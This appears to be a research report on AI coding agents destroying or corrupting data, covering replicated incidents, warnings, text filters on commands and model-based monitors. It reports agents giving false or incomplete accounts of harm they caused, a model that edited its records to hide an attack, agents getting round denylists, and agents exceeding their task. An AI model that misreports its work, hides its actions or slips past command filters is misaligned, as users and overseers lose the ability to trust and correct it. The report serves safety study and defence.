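A program scores each result by breaking the document into its parts and comparing them with the original's. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The researchers also tried simpler ways of comparing documents, including asking GPT 5.4 to judge the similarity. None of these explained more than 25% of the variation in the detailed scores, which suggests that having a model skim two versions and decide whether they match may be unreliable.

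Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the three strongest and one older model for comparison. A severe failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
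| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about half. Sudden, severe failures caused about 80% of the total loss, and between them a document could go through several edits almost unharmed. With GPT 5.4, only 14% of runs had a severe failure in the first round trip, so a user who carefully checked only the first result would usually have been reassured, in many cases wrongly.

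The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Weaker models mostly dropped content, while the strongest mostly kept the right number of items but got some of them wrong. Counting lines or entries would catch missing content but not these wrong items.

In the main experiment, models rewrote documents without any tools, whereas a coding agent can change one line and leave the rest alone. Four models were therefore also tested with a basic harness that could read and write files and run code. All four did slightly worse with it, and GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The harness was deliberately simple, so a commercial one might do better.

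The tasks reorganise whole documents, which is harder than most everyday edits, and the loss builds up over 20 of them, so the result doesn't mean that an agent ruins a quarter of everything it edits. Python code was an exception, because 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Coding agents may be safer with the code itself than with the data and documents stored beside it. The models all date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably lose less, since scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

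An agent can also damage its own notes by repeatedly rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which the coding agent OpenCode had almost complete freedom to manage a memory of past problems. With each of four models, the notes at first made the agent more accurate than it was without them, but its accuracy later declined as it kept revising them. Accuracy peaked at a different point for stronger models. A user watching the agent save its notes would have seen only routine updates.

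### What agents report and what users notice

Zhong and colleagues recorded how agents reacted to the harm they had caused in the 207 incidents and exploits, where this was known. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent that gave a false account claimed to have fixed 15 out of 15 errors in a document, but it had invented data and made the document worse.

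Users seem to do much better, but the figures leave out accidents that nobody noticed, because those are never reported. Where users' awareness is known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed (figures are rounded). The 8% are cases that security researchers reported, mostly stolen credentials. In the remaining cases, every user noticed eventually, about nine in ten of them immediately.

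The collection must also undercount damage that was discovered late. It ends in March 2026, so it leaves out damage that an agent did that winter and somebody found in the summer. After a few months, the person who finds a wrong figure may not connect it with an agent, especially if the commit message described the change as a clean-up. The missing cases therefore probably include many more altered values than deleted folders.

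Experiments can avoid this problem by checking for harm directly. Wang and colleagues used code to inspect the files and records after each session of their replications, and compared the result with what the agent told the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). An agent's closing summary is therefore a poor way to find out whether it broke something. These sessions include deletions and leaks as well as bad writes, and they come from simulations of reported incidents, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary use.

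### Error or concealment

A false report can be an honest mistake. GitHub's Copilot erased a file's contents and then said "No problems occurred", which Zhong and colleagues give as an example of an agent that could not see what it had done. A false report is concealment only if the agent had evidence of the harm and then misled the user about it. The final message alone is rarely enough to tell which happened, because the wording may be the same in both cases.

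The transcript of the session, which includes the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls, is better evidence. Wang and colleagues had a model examine 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found none in which the agent mentioned the hazard in its own text before acting. This suggests that the harm itself was usually a mistake. The agents could still have covered it up afterwards, by discovering the damage and leaving it out of their summaries.

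METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent exceeded its task. A language model assigned the scores within each level of severity. In 25 incidents the agent combined overreach with deception, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if it had been in use.

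The 44 incidents are a selection, so 25 of 44 is not the share of agents that deceive people. METR picked 18 of them from its own tests. Another 24 came from public documents, which a language model searched for cases described in enough detail. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 were in an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment shared the last 2 anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes that most of the public cases happened in real use.

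The absence of erased logs from the list is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that destroyed the record of its actions would have been much less likely to end up on it. METR also says it can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

In a later case, an agent hid its actions more actively. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The institute found out because its general monitoring, which did not depend on the agent's account, picked up unusual network traffic.

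Logs of this kind can expose an agent that hides what it knows, but they are less useful when the agent is unaware of the problem. In the Unity case, a log of the tool calls would have shown a correct request followed by a success message. Only the file itself would have shown that 149,334 lines were missing.

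## Reported incidents rebuilt as experiments

Inspecting a file after the session shows what an agent did to it, but not what led to the damage. People who report incidents usually blame something in the environment, such as a database that the tests shared with the live site. Nobody can rerun the original session without the suspected cause to see whether the data would have survived, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents from their catalogue using ROGUE-AI, their framework for testing incident reports. They ran agents on each rebuilt incident with and without the hazard blamed in the report.

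### From a report to two copies of a project

The work begins with an AI agent that reads the report and writes down what it claims, in five parts. For the Replit deletion, the claim looks like this:

| Part of the claim | The Replit incident |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair a broken search for executives in a demo application |
| Environment | A code repository during a code freeze |
| Hazard | The tests use the production database |
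| Action | Run the tests |
| Harm | The production records disappear |

A second agent builds the project. It may use only facts from the report and its primary sources, and it fills gaps with neutral defaults, such as a generic system prompt. In the Replit replication, the model under test works offline in a container with a real shell. The README states that preview, test and production share one database, and the test setup recreates the table of executives. A model that runs `make test` to check its repair therefore deletes 1,206 records. No tool has a name like `delete_prod_db`, because that would reveal the experiment's purpose.

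The builder also makes a second copy, called the matched control. It has the same task, freeze and reason to run the tests, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

Several checks come before the real runs. A reckless script must cause the harm in the copy with the hazard but not in the control, and a careful script must cause no harm in either. Code compares the files, tools and prompts of the two copies, which should differ only in the hazard. A model from another vendor then works through the task without running it, to judge whether ordinary work would lead to the hazard. It sends the build back if the builder has added a rule or pressure that the incident report doesn't mention.

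Each model then attempts the task three times in each copy. After every session, code checks the final state of the files and records to determine whether the harm occurred.

### How much harm the hazard adds

Wang and colleagues define the effect of a hazard *H* on a harm *h* as the difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

Here do(*H*) means that the experimenters put the hazard in place themselves, and do(¬*H*) means that they removed it. The share of sessions with harm in each condition estimates each probability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions, so the estimate for that model is:

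64/357 − 1/549 = 17.9% − 0.2% = 17.7 percentage points

Subtracting the control rate matters because a model can cause harm on a task even without the hazard. If the model had also caused harm in 15% of the control sessions, the hazard would account for only about three percentage points. The control figure includes some easier controls, which also lack whatever made the action attractive, but this makes little difference because one harmful session would be well under 1% of the matched controls too.

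The full set has 108 replications of 96 incidents, and 48 of the replications involve no attacker. Ten are labeled "wrong target", the most common cause among incidents with real-world harm.

| Model | All 108, with the hazard | All 108, controls | 48 without an attacker, with the hazard | 10 with a wrong target, with the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 17% |
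| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 21% |

These percentages apply to sessions where an agent encounters a known hazard while doing ordinary work. Most real sessions presumably contain no such hazard, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

Harm rates varied far more by incident than by model. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variance, and differences between the five models explain 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and only some did in the other 39. In those 39, an average can hide differences between models. For example, agents wiped the production rows in about half of the Replit sessions overall, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 66 attempts, counting later reruns.

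Newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions with a hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications. The comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error ruled out another 15. The result may not hold for the full set.

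With only three sessions per condition, chance could have produced some of the individual results. To check, Wang and colleagues ran 15 of the replications another 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna. The same replications caused harm as before, and none of the 600 further control sessions did.

### What the agents had read

A harmful step is harder to excuse if the agent had already seen evidence of the hazard. In 64 of the 164 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues had a model examine, the output of an earlier tool call had shown the hazard, for example in a list of zero-byte placeholder files. The agent quoted such evidence in 15 sessions without treating it as a risk. No agent named the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions.

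In the other 100 sessions, the judging model found no earlier output that showed the hazard. A monitor that read only the transcript would also have lacked this information, and would have had to inspect the machine to find the hazard.

Wang and colleagues separately tested what would have changed the agent's decision, which a transcript can't show. They took 208 harmful sessions by all five models, cut each one off at the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They then repeated this with one edit at a time, such as a warning or a reworded request. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

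- In 63 sessions, it was enough to remove the request for the harmful step or the pressure in the task.
- In 53 sessions, a warning was enough whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had not known about the hazard.
- In 42 sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step and no edit halved the harm, even a warning in the last output before it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of these.
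- Only 14 sessions were rare slips that the model seldom repeated.

A session could have several causes, and some sessions fitted none of these descriptions. In the 63 sessions where the task invited the harm, the harm would be hard to catch by comparing the agent's action with the user's request, because the two would appear to match.

### Warnings and their wording

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues reran whole sessions with one element changed. For each model, they chose the 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm most reliably, so the starting rates of harm are high by design. The notes in the table appeared after every tool output.

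| Change to the session | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note that does not mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note of the neutral note's length that states both | 2.5% to 62% |
| The existing rule, restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the task, which the task does not mention | 67% to 100% |
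| A safe way to do the task, which the task names | 17% to 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of harm with the full warning, at 1 of 40 sessions. With a note that gave only the fact, its rate was 58%. In the Replit replication, the full warning stated that the tests drop the production database. The results with the neutral note make it unlikely that an interruption alone would have made the agents more careful.

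Agents seem to have trouble working out what a fact implies, and a second benchmark is consistent with that. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic project folders. In 241 of the tasks, a README, a code comment or a settings file hinted that doing what the user asked would be dangerous. The models caused harm in 82.5% of these runs, compared with 68.3% in tasks where the danger lay only in how the agent chose to do the work. The tasks differ in other ways, so the hints may not have increased harm, but they plainly did little to prevent it. The rates are higher than ROGUE-AI's partly because *SABER* excludes runs in which the agent made no progress.

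The hints in SABER were in files that the agent might have read long before it acted, whereas Wang and colleagues repeated their warnings after every output. They recommend warning the agent at the step where it acts, but their own edits only weakly support that timing. A late warning worked where an early one failed in 6 sessions, and the reverse happened in 19. Stating the consequence in the warning has better support, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

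Wang and colleagues could write these warnings because they had placed the hazards themselves. A tool's developers sometimes know about its hazards too. Prisma's developers, for example, know that the tool clears whatever database it receives as the shadow database, so they could make it print a warning first. But when a hazard comes from one project's settings, somebody has to find it before anyone can write a warning.

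*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) rebuilt the UK AI Security Institute's incident in simulation and found that the model often attacked even where it stated, in answer to a direct question, that an attack would harm real people.

### Ten replications in Codex and Claude Code

All of these results come from a simple harness that Wang and colleagues wrote. To see whether commercial harnesses give different results, they ran ten replications of destructive actions in Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They switched off approval prompts in both products.

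Only the iCloud placeholder deletion recurred, and it did so in all three sessions with each product. In the other nine replications, neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions or in the controls. Those nine include the Replit deletion, `terraform destroy` with an old state file, an environment that the agent deletes and recreates, and screenshots in a public repository.

The placeholder case only partly supports the conclusion that agents now avoid blatant damage and that the remaining harm is the kind nobody can foresee. The hazard is well hidden because a copied placeholder has the right checksum (a short code people compare to confirm that two files are identical) and so passes the user's own check. But the agent then deletes the originals with `rm`, a visibly risky command, so the action itself is context-dependent rather than ordinary-looking.

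The 30-fold reruns with GPT-5.6-luna point in a similar direction:

| Replication | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| Cleanup script that reaches the home directory | 30 of 30 |
| Recursive deletion through links | 30 of 30 |
| Copy of iCloud placeholders, then deletion | 28 of 30 |
| Replit deletion during a code freeze | 0 of 60 |
| Environment deleted and recreated | 0 of 30 |

In the top three, the deletion reaches further than a reader would expect from the folder or file the agent means to remove. But the Replit hazard is hidden too. The nine incidents that did not recur in the products also include a build that pushes to the main branch as a side effect, and a wrapper program in the repository that sits on the shell's search path. An agent seems unlikely to spot either from a command's wording.

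An agent can also avoid a hazard without noticing it. In the Replit replication, both agents stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze. That protected the records, but it doesn't show that either agent understood where the tests would write. Without the freeze, the result might have been different.

Ten incidents are too few to settle the question, and three sessions of each are too few to show that an incident no longer happens. Zero harmful sessions out of three is compatible with a true harm rate as high as 56%, by the statistical method Wang and colleagues use for their own limits. Only one incident recurred, so the effect of a hidden hazard cannot be separated from everything else about that case. The deletions through the cleanup script and the links, which recurred every time with GPT-5.6-luna, were not among the ten that ran in the products.

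The answer may also change with the model. In the researchers' own harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in four of the same ten replications. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cause the placeholder deletion there, although at least four of the five earlier models had. A fair test would need many incidents at each level of obviousness, with the levels fixed before anyone saw the results.

### Where a replication can depart from the incident

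Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of 108 replications, but this figure includes older models and revised builds. The five main models caused harm in 57 replications. Older or weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the harm in another 23 without any change to the build. A further 16 replications reproduced it in later rounds, some after the researchers gave the agent more turns or restored a product feature that the incident report had left out.

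The last 12 experiments never reproduced the reported behavior. Seven of them involve destructive actions or cloud operations, including attempts to rebuild the Kiro and Terraform incidents. The public accounts describe the destructive step but little of what came before it, so the builder had to guess what the agent had read and what the user had told it. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the report, because the guess may have left out whatever prompted the mistake.

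Even one sentence in a prompt can affect how often an agent exceeds its authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. In Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6, removing that statement raised the share of sessions with out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. Those figures come from 76 hand-picked scenarios, and with GLM-4.6 the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set that also varied the requests in other ways. Most incident reports omit the prompt, and a neutral substitute may be safer or riskier than what the user wrote.

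To test how much the results depend on the builder, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, the overall rate of harm was about the same, at 11 of 30 sessions in the new builds and 11 of 33 in the old. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the hazard led to harm in only one of the two versions. With only three sessions per build, some of these differences may be due to chance rather than the builder. The average over many replications is more reliable than the result for any one incident.

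One smaller problem is that in seven of the replications that reproduced, the control differed from the other copy in more than the hazard, so something else may explain part of the effect. Another is that models might recognise a famous incident from their training data and behave better than usual. Three models that saw the opening of each replication could name the right incident for only 12 of the 108, and those 12 reproduced about as often as the rest.

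A more serious limit is that ROGUE-AI's main runs all used the same harness, so they can't show how much the harness matters. Hu and colleagues found that models kept much the same ranking across three agent loops, but other work finds large differences between products. In the benchmark from Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted out of scope in 1.1% of sessions inside OpenHands, an open-source harness, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same seven researchers, covers 10,000 sessions across four harnesses and five models. It attributes 56% of the variation between these combinations to the harness and 21% to the model. ROGUE-AI's figure of 2% for the model doesn't contradict this, because its total variation also includes the large differences between incidents.

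It is also unclear which harnesses are safer. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first benchmark and the highest in SNARE, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 42.8% of its sessions. SNARE counts any unrequested new or deleted file and steers its runs toward the kinds of scenario that have already caused trouble, which may explain part of the reversal. In the ten product tests, each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and the same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 in the researchers' harness. With so few harmful sessions, these tests could easily have missed a real difference between the harnesses.

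## Filters that match the text of commands

Harnesses differ in which shell commands they run immediately, which they hold for the user's approval and which they refuse. Most decide partly with a filter that matches the command's text. Zhong and colleagues compared the filters in six major harnesses and looked for filter failures in their 290 reports.

Harnesses need filters because an agent can bypass the rules on built-in tools, for example by printing a forbidden password file with a shell program. Such gaps contributed to 77 of the reports.

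### How a filter decides

A rule consists of a pattern and a decision. Google's *Policy engine*, a guide to the Gemini CLI, gives this example:

```
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "rm -rf"
decision = "deny"
```

The first line limits the rule to shell commands, and the second gives the text a command must begin with to match. If the agent requests `rm -rf /`, which would delete everything on the machine, the harness blocks it. The harness also blocks `rm -rf output`, whatever the `output` folder contains.

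This is a prefix pattern, the simplest kind. In a wildcard pattern, a star stands for any text, so `git push *` covers a push to any destination. A regular expression can also describe alternatives, so `^rm -(rf|fr)` matches commands that start with either `rm -rf` or `rm -fr`.

A Claude Code user can deny `rm -rf *`, require approval for `git push *` and allow `npm test *`. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first matching rule applies.

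| The agent's command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | The allow rule matches |
| `git push origin main` | Waits for the user | The ask rule matches |
| `npm test && git push origin main` | Waits for the user | The harness splits the line, and the ask rule matches the second part |
| `rm -rf output` | Refused | The deny rule matches |
| `terraform destroy` | Depends on the mode | No rule matches |

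In Manual mode, the harness would ask the user about the last command. In auto mode, it would pass the command to the reviewing model.

Because deny rules come first, a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad ban. A user who denies every `aws` command can't then allow the one that lists stored files. Codex has the same limitation because, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, it applies the strictest decision when several rules match.

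If a filter didn't split the line into separate commands, it could let a forbidden command through along with a permitted one. Codex splits only simple chains of commands. If a script uses variables, wildcards or other advanced features, Codex checks the whole script against its rules as one command. Claude Code asks for approval if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

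### Rules in six harnesses

The filters that Zhong and colleagues compared vary widely in size:

| Harness | Default rules | Lines of code | Rules that users can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Not public | Wildcard |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 | Prefix |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 | Wildcard |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 | Regular expression |
| Cursor | None | None | Wildcard, to allow only |
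| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 | Regular expression, to allow or deny but not ask |

More rules don't necessarily mean more protection, because a rule can exist to let commands through. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, for instance, describes Copilot's terminal setting as the one that decides which commands run without confirmation. OpenAI (2026) published two rules from its own internal setup, and both allow commands. One covers `kubectl`, a program for managing clusters of servers:

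```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

These three subcommands display information, so engineers can investigate a fault without approving each command. A `kubectl` command that deletes something doesn't match, so other rules or a reviewer must decide whether to allow it.

The amount of code is a better guide to how hard it is to filter commands. Copilot's filter has about 46 lines of code per rule, presumably because much of the code parses the shell command before any rule can apply.

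In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a Cursor user asks for harmless commands to run freely and for `rm` to require permission every time. The denylist setting had disappeared, and the agent could apparently delete project files without asking. Cursor says its Auto-review mode now uses a model to review shell commands that need more access than the sandbox permits.

### What filters do well

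A computer can check a command against a few hundred patterns almost instantly, at no noticeable cost and without sending the command to a model. The same rules always give the same answer for the same command. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* warns that its reviewing model is "non-deterministic" and sometimes allows commands it should block or blocks commands it should allow. For strict control, it recommends a list of allowed commands and manual approval for the rest.

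People can also test a rule before they rely on it. In Codex, whoever writes a rule can list examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. Codex can also show what decision a given command would receive and which rules produced it. A team can store its rules with the project's code and review every change to them. After an incident, the team can look up the rule that let the command through, whereas it is much harder to trace why a model judged a command acceptable.

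Persuasion can't change a filter's decision. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a matching action before the reviewing model receives it, and Anthropic states that neither the model nor the user's intent can override the rule. If a prompt injection persuades the agent to request a forbidden command, the rule still blocks it. Rules also remain in force after compaction, unlike Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, and Anthropic recommends an ask or deny rule for any condition that must remain in force.

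Filters are well suited to catching obvious accidents, such as an agent erasing a home directory, because the agent doesn't disguise the command and a rule against it rarely blocks legitimate work.

OpenAI combines rules with a sandbox and a second agent, even for its own staff. Codex works inside the sandbox, the rules cover commands that need to run outside it, and the second agent reviews many of the remaining requests.

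### Replaying the commands from real incidents

Running the original commands through a filter would show how many incidents it would have stopped. Squidbrake's benchmark does this with 12 incidents, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of them its rules caught. No other test of this kind appears to have been published.

Even a high score would be hard to interpret, because a filter that blocks everything would catch all 12, and so would one written after reading the reports, with a rule for each. The eight destructive commands below show how much the result depends on hindsight. They come from public accounts of incidents, except the last, which is a user's equivalent of the line the agent ran. The third column shows the results of Google's example rule. The fourth shows the results after adding patterns that match recursive folder deletion in Windows, `terraform destroy` and `volumeDelete`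 anywhere in the text.

| Incident | Telling part of the command | Google's rule | With three more patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer's home directory | `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox` | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | Blocked | Blocked |
| Antigravity, drive D | `rmdir /s /q d:\` | Missed | Blocked |
| Codex for Windows | `rd /s /q` | Missed | Blocked |
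| DataTalks.Club | `terraform destroy` | Missed | Blocked |
| PocketOS | `volumeDelete` | Missed | Blocked |
| Supabase and Prisma | `prisma migrate diff` | Missed | Missed |
| Antigravity, firmware files | `open(path, "w").write(` | Missed | Missed |

Three extra patterns raise the score from two to six, but few people would have thought to include `volumeDelete` before the PocketOS incident. The last two commands contain no word for deletion. Somebody could still write a rule against `prisma migrate diff` with a shadow database, but it would also block developers who supplied the correct address.

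These eight commands are all well-known cases, so we can't use either score to estimate the share of incidents that a filter would stop. A fair test would set the rules first, then run them on newly collected incidents and on ordinary sessions.

### Different commands with the same effect

Zhong and colleagues found that guardrail failures contributed to 147 of their 290 reports. In 52 of these, the filter checked the command's wording and missed its effect. The 147 also include the 77 reports about the gap between built-in tools and the shell, and 41 about sandboxes that did not suit the work. A report can fall into more than one of these groups.

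One reason these filters fail is that a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. A user can ban `rm` to prevent deletion, but other programs can also delete files, and so can a line of code in most programming languages. Wang and colleagues likewise found that some attacks got past checks on an action's form by taking a different form.

An agent can get past a rule without an attacker's help and without appearing to try. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a Cursor user had banned `npm` because the agent kept starting a server. The agent then put a server setting before `npm` in the command, a normal way to configure a program, and the server started. The ban apparently applied only to commands that began with `npm`.

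Harness developers can fix such a gap once they know about it. Claude Code's deny rules now match a program even if settings come before its name, or if it is inside a loop or nested command. But Anthropic says that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because an agent can start the same program in forms that the rule doesn't match.

Allow rules fail more safely than lists of banned commands. If the agent writes a command in an unexpected form, a list of banned commands misses it, whereas a list of allowed commands leaves it to the user or another check. However, allow rules interrupt the user more often. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to permit downloads only from GitHub addresses that begin with `http`. The rule doesn't match if the agent uses `https` or puts an option before the address, so a harmless download may need approval.

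### The same command with different effects

A longer list of patterns can narrow that gap, but it can't help when the same command has different effects, as when `npm test` empties a temporary database in one project and the live database in another.

Sometimes the difference does show in the text. `find` normally just searches for files, so Claude Code runs it without asking. But `find` also has options that delete the files it finds. If a command includes one of these options, the harness asks the user first in Manual mode. Zhong and colleagues describe attacks that exploited such options to make allowed commands write files or run code.

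Git commands are harder to judge because a project's folder can contain hooks, which are programs that Git starts automatically. The same Git command may only display information in one folder but run somebody's code in another. The text of a command doesn't show whether a folder has hooks, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks for approval whenever a command moves to a different folder and then runs Git, even if both parts normally only read. Users therefore have to approve many harmless commands so that the harness can catch the rare harmful one.

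Broad allow rules, by contrast, permit too much. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` lets any Python program run. When a session enters auto mode, Anthropic suspends the rules it knows are this broad, though it describes its list of them as a best effort.

### Two dropped tables

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case in which a rule against dangerous database commands would have stopped only legitimate work. Three developers on one team had turned off their agents' approval prompts because routine confirmations interrupted them. Their machines held credentials for production databases. While debugging, two of the agents issued `DROP TABLE` commands on production systems.

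Each command deleted a scratch table, a temporary table that the developer had created shortly before and planned to rebuild. A review of the agents' sessions and the database logs found that both deletions matched the authorised work and that no production data was lost. In an incident report, the same description of the commands would probably be followed by an account of lost customer records.

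A filter that denied `DROP TABLE` would have produced two false positives and prevented no harm. Restricting the rule to production would not have helped, because these were production systems. The commands were harmless because of the tables' purpose, which the operation's name doesn't indicate.

A naming convention could put that fact into the command's text. If every temporary table had a name beginning with `scratch_`, a rule could allow the deletion of those tables and block the deletion of any others. This would work only if developers and agents followed the convention. It would also fail if the agent put the database commands in a file and ran it, because a filter on shell commands would then have only the file's name to match.

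Salomon and colleagues don't find the outcome reassuring. Nothing in the team's setup distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran, so a mistaken deletion would have gone through just as easily. They argue for fixing the access that allowed this instead of focusing on individual commands. They work for a security company, Bluebear Security, and the records of the case are confidential. They present the case as an illustration, not an estimate of how common such cases are.

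Rules that block legitimate work can also leave users with less protection than before. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who wanted the agent to clean up some duplicate files. Delete protection covered all deletions, so the user had to switch it off to allow the cleanup. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### An error rate that nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have published a false positive rate for text filters on real agent traffic. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports zero false positives for a system that applies fixed rules before other checks, but the result comes from a test Fokou designed, not from developers' sessions.

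Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, but that figure doesn't give the rate either, because it leaves out the harmless commands that ran without a prompt.

Suppose users receive 100 prompts and accept 93, all for harmless commands. If another 300 harmless commands ran without a prompt, the harness interrupted 93 of the 393 harmless commands, or 24%. If 3,000 ran without a prompt, it interrupted 93 of 3,093, or 3%. The acceptance rate is 93% in both cases, but interrupting 24% of harmless commands would be a serious nuisance, while interrupting 3% might be tolerable.

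To measure the rate properly, researchers would need complete logs of ordinary sessions and a judgement on whether each command was harmful. They would also have to decide whether a prompt for approval counts as a block. A prompt only delays the work rather than stopping it as a refusal does, but an agent running overnight may wait until morning in either case.

### Leaving the decision to a person

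Defenders of filters can reply that a filter only needs to flag commands that might be harmful, so that somebody who knows more can decide whether to allow them. This would have worked well for the scratch tables. A developer who had just created a table would probably recognise its name in a prompt, approve the deletion in seconds, and notice if the agent had named a different table.

But nobody on that team would have seen the prompt, because all three developers had switched prompts off. In the filesystem study, Zhong and colleagues found that inadequate user review contributed to the harm in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had automatic approval, often through a "YOLO mode" that skips prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and six reports involved both problems.

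Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. The counts alone don't prove this, since some people may turn prompts off just to work faster, and the collection contains only reported sessions. But Salomon and colleagues say their three developers made their choice because routine confirmations interrupted the work, which fits the explanation.

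The reply is therefore strongest for rules that rarely apply and whose prompts name something the user will recognise. In Claude Code, an ask rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, so a user can leave routine commands to the reviewing model and require their own approval for a short list. In a simple version from UT Austin teaching slides, the agent may run `git status` freely but must ask before `git push`.

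The list of allow rules is hard to keep short when approval prompts offer to add to it. Claude Code's option to stop asking can save up to five allow rules from one compound command. Codex may also propose a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggested prefix carefully. If a tired user accepts a rule without reading it, the filter still applies it in later sessions.

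In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The approval prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script changed only one word, which a two-line comparison of the file could have shown. Below the script, Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. By accepting, the user would have also allowed later edits of the same kind to other files.

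## Monitors that judge what an action means

When users stop reading approval prompts, a second model can review the agent's actions instead. This monitor can take the user's request into account. For example, it can block `git push --force`, which overwrites the history of a shared project, if the user only asked the agent to "tidy this up", but allow it if the user said "force-push this branch". Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published its design and several tests of it, and outside researchers have also tested it.

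### A tool call's route through auto mode

Many tool calls never reach the monitor. Anthropic describes the route in this order:

1. The harness applies the user's rules and a built-in list of tools that can't change anything. A call that they allow runs at once.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, on the grounds that somebody can inspect them later through version control.
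3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the monitor. In the first stage, the model gives a bare yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs.
4. If it does, the model reads the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The first stage uses little compute because the model writes only one token. The second stage uses more, but it runs only on flagged calls. After a block, the session continues, and the harness gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer path instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness escalates to the user.

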